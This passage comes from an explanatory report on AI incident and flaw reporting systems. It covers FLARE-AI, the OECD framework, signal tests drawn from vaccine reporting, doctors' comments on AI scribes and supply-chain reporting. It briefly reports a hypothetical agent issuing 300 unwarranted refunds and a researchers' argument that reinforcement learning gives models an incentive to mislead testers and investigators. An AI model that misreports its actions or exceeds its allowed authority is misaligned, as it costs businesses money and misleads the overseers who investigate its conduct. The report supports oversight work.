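In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. Their difficulties led to changes in the form. The label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because choosing the original seemed to mean admitting wrongdoing. The form also gained separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, since a flaw such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

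These sessions are good evidence about which questions confuse people, but they can't show whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

Sharing reports could even slow triage down. If refuting a false report takes three hours, as in the earlier calculation for curl, and someone sends it to 12 organisations that don't talk to each other, they will spend 36 hours on it in total. Language models have already made such reports easy to write, and a form with a dozen tick-boxes makes them easy to send. A coordinator that checks each report once before forwarding it would avoid most of the waste, but would also delay urgent reports.

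The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, sets out 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, so that countries and institutions can describe incidents in the same way. By Longpre and colleagues' count, it covers 21 kinds of information, one fewer than FLARE-AI. The framework has no public reporting form, but some countries, including the Netherlands, use it internally to share information. A government could use it to compare incidents from several agencies, but a researcher would still need somewhere to report a flaw. FLARE-AI doesn't replace official reports, because it doesn't format submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

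### Secrets, transcripts and duplicates

A central store of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by letting people create a report without storing it on a server. But every recipient then has a copy, and any of them could leak the flaw. The design would therefore send the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

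Transcripts raise a similar problem. When a chatbot mishandles a user's suicidal thoughts, the conversation is the most useful evidence, but it may also be the most private thing the user has ever written. FLARE-AI's design includes software that scans free text for personal information. This can catch a name or phone number, but a job, an illness and a small town may together identify someone. It would be safer to send the session ID only to the provider, which already has the conversation, and to send everyone else a short summary.

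Sharing also makes reports harder to count. If Dana sends her report to three databases, it may be counted as three incidents. Each FLARE-AI report has its own identifier, so the databases could recognise copies if they kept the identifier. That wouldn't help when two customers report the same flaw in different words. Security researchers suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, but similar symptoms can have different causes, as they did in the complaints about Claude Code.

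Copies would also spoil capture-recapture estimates, because the overlap between two databases would mostly show how many people had ticked both boxes.

### When there is nothing to patch

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows why some flaws in AI systems don't suit the usual computer security practice of keeping a flaw private until the developer has fixed it. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, calls a problem a "security vulnerability" only if it is reproducible, almost everyone agrees it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and it has a feasible technical fix. It calls most of the problems it finds "behavioral flaws", such as patterns that make a system less trustworthy or harm its users' wellbeing.

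Dana's case fails the test because no attacker is involved. Publishing it wouldn't help anyone do harm, and withholding it for 90 days would let more customers rely on the wrong answer. FLARE-AI's early question about bad intentions is therefore a sensible way to separate reports that need secrecy from those that don't. However, FLARE-AI's list of flaws still draws on categories from OWASP, a software security project, while its list of harms comes from AIAAIC. Someone complaining about a flattering chatbot may find it easier to describe the harm than to choose the flaw.

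### Many reports about one system

Even if every report reached the supplier, the supplier would still have only separate complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting* as a way to draw conclusions from such complaints. It has four parts: one system to evaluate, the people it affects, an administrator who collects their reports, and a rule for when the collected reports should lead to action.

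Suppose a consumer group collects complaints about the supplier's chatbot from customers of every shop that uses it. The group decides in advance to test the chatbot and publish the results if complaints about returns pass a certain level, so no single customer has to prove anything. The AI Incident Database can't easily be used this way because it covers thousands of systems, and a few news stories about each reveal little about how it behaves.

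The possible administrators differ in what they can do with the results. The supplier has the logs and can repair the chatbot, but it can also ignore the results or hide them. A shop can change how it uses the chatbot and put pressure on the supplier. The consumer group has no logs and no control over the chatbot, so it depends on publicity or the courts, and its funding may run out.

Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that has all these parts, but some narrower projects have come close. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used a browser extension to collect examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change its algorithm.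 FairFare, which collects data on rideshare drivers' pay, helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension for auditing, no longer exists.

### What vaccine reporting does differently

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has worked this way for decades. Patients may report a health problem after a vaccination, while manufacturers and health professionals must report certain problems. A single report is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the problem, because people fall ill for many reasons. Officials look for problems that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate them.

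Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or other company involved, which has to respond. This helps individual customers. Academics have also found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no case in which such patterns led to enforcement or new laws. The data could support both uses, but the bureau designed its system around helping individual customers.

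*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) tested how quickly VAERS reports could have revealed that Covid vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies found that young men were most at risk. The researchers replayed the reports in order and checked after each one whether any of 29 groups, defined by age and sex, made up a far larger share of the reports than of the vaccinated population.

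Men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to stand out in every version of the test. Detecting the excess took between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the statistical method and on how large an excess the test required. Run in real time, the test would have flagged this group between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The fastest result came from a method that protects only approximately against false alarms, and the stricter methods needed at least 61 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 stood out later, partly because regulators didn't authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

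This shows that a few dozen reports can be enough, at least when one group stands out strongly. In the replay, though, the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Someone watching in February would have had to pick it from a long list of possible side effects, although the doctors' case reports might have suggested it.

### A signal test, step by step

The same test could show whether the furniture chatbot treats some customers worse than others. Suppose 20% of the people who ask it about returns write in Spanish. The consumer group receives 200 reports of wrong answers, and 70 of them (35%) come from Spanish speakers. Their share of the reports is 1.75 times their share of the users. That ratio is the product of two others:

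share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the rate at which Spanish speakers get harmful answers, divided by the average rate for all customers. Relative reporting is the number of reports they send per harmful answer, divided by the average for all customers. The consumer group knows only the product of these two ratios, 1.75, so its conclusion about harm depends on what it assumes about reporting.

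| Reports per harmful answer, compared with the average | Harm to Spanish speakers, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 3.5 times |
| The same | 1.75 times |
| 25% more | 1.4 times |
| 75% more | The same |

Dai, Gradu and colleagues use the third row as their example. If the consumer group is confident that Spanish speakers send at most 25% more reports per harmful answer than average, it can conclude that they suffer at least 1.4 times the average harm. The group needs only a believable upper limit on the reporting rate, not the exact rate.

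Reluctance to report can hide a real problem. If Spanish speakers got harmful answers at twice the average rate but sent half as many reports for each one, they would make up exactly 20% of the reports, and the test would not detect the problem. This could easily happen if the complaint form were only in English.

A campaign can make a fair chatbot look biased. Suppose the chatbot treats everyone equally, and 40 of the 200 reports come from Spanish speakers. Someone then urges members of a Spanish-language group to complain, and 50 who never had a wrong answer do. Spanish speakers now account for 90 of 250 reports, or 36%, which is 1.8 times their share of users. Collecting more such reports would make the false result look more certain. The supplier could expose the campaign by checking session IDs against its logs. The consumer group would have to contact a random sample of the people who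 complained and ask for evidence.

A high ratio can also arise by chance when there are few reports. If only 20 people had complained and seven of them spoke Spanish, the ratio would again be 1.75. But even with no real difference, at least seven of the 20 would be Spanish speakers about 9% of the time.

The test also requires the number of users in each group. The supplier can see which language people write in but probably doesn't know their age or ethnicity. Dai, Gradu and colleagues couldn't look for differences by race in the VAERS data because the reports didn't record race.

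The best response to a signal about a chatbot is to run an experiment. The consumer group could ask the returns question several hundred times in each language and compare the error rates. That would be much cheaper than a medical study, and the result wouldn't depend on who chose to complain.

### What doctors said about AI scribes

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards such a system in a large US hospital network. They collected comments that doctors typed into an AI scribe, the kind of software that wrote the false note about psychedelic mushrooms. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written comments on 467 appointments (0.93%), and 415 of the 470 doctors never left one.

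After removing 77 comments unrelated to safety, the researchers used software to group the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering off a drug. Other doctors reported that the scribe had invented conditions, left out discussions of surgical risks or confused patients with the relatives who came with them.

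The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. Most of these seem to have come from one specialist, so the size of the group doesn't necessarily mean the scribe was bad at sleep medicine. A single doctor (not necessarily that specialist) wrote 151 of the 467 comments. When Dai, Huang and colleagues allowed each doctor at most ten comments, medication still accounted for 21 of the remaining 101, so the medication problem is unlikely to be one person's complaint. The sleep group shrank to 13.

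The hospital can't calculate an error rate from this. A doctor who spots a wrong dose may correct it without reporting it, so a note that nobody reported may still have been wrong. Some of the comments the study counted as safety-related were about formatting or missing phone numbers. In a separate survey, other doctors praised the scribes for reducing the typing errors people make when they take notes while listening. Dai, Huang and colleagues present their results as signals that problems exist. To estimate the rate of medication errors, the hospital could have pharmacists check a random sample of notes against the recordings, if it keeps them.

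### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

The scribe comments were voluntary. CSET argues that no single way of collecting reports is enough, and recommends combining three. Companies would have to report certain serious incidents. People and organisations without that duty could voluntarily report other incidents. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible channel. All reports would go to bodies independent of the companies.

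CSET bases this on experience in other industries. Voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. In cybersecurity, the government has increasingly replaced voluntary standards with mandatory reporting. Transport has investigation boards that look for the root causes of accidents, and CSET wants a similar agency for AI.

VAERS is a small hybrid of this kind, since some contributors are required to report and others do so voluntarily. Its reports are comparable because they all go into one database about one type of product. CSET proposes a looser, *federated* system for AI, in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and each agency adapts them to its own field. For example, the agency for medical devices could ask about the patient while still recording the product and version in the same way as the other agencies.

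The United States now has many parts of a system for sharing reports, such as state reporting laws and California's public portal, but it lacks common requirements. Results so far are not encouraging. GovAI points out that even though several jurisdictions already required reports, the public learned about recent incidents involving AI agents from researchers, AI companies, firms the agents had breached and government evaluators.

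### Failures that no single company can see

An agent's failure may leave evidence with several companies. Suppose the furniture supplier downloads an open model, runs it on rented servers and connects it to another company's payment service so it can issue refunds. One weekend the agent refunds 300 customers who never returned anything. The supplier has the agent's instructions, the payment company has the transactions, and the shop notices that money is missing. The model's developer sees none of this, because it doesn't control the servers.

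In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that this threshold can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, what tools they have and where people use them. They would therefore extend incident reporting to the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy open models.

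This would catch the refunds, but it would also produce up to three reports of one event, each describing a different part. A shared identifier, such as the transaction number, would let an investigator link them. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents. The OECD's framework could provide some of the common fields, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which can afford to connect their systems. Small companies would therefore need cheap ways to comply.

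Investigators should be careful with the agent's own explanation of what it did, and the payment company's transaction log is better evidence. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a common training method that rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this.

Supply-chain reporting works less well when the person running the model is the wrongdoer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself between devices, powered by AI models that anyone can download. It adapted its strategy as it spread. A criminal who released one wouldn't file a report, and no provider would have logs. The evidence would come from the owners of infected devices, who might not know that AI was involved. A coordinator would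 therefore need to accept incomplete reports and compare the technical traces.

A signal test would be of little use here. Nobody knows how many people run a downloaded model or who they are, so the share of reports can't be compared with the share of users.
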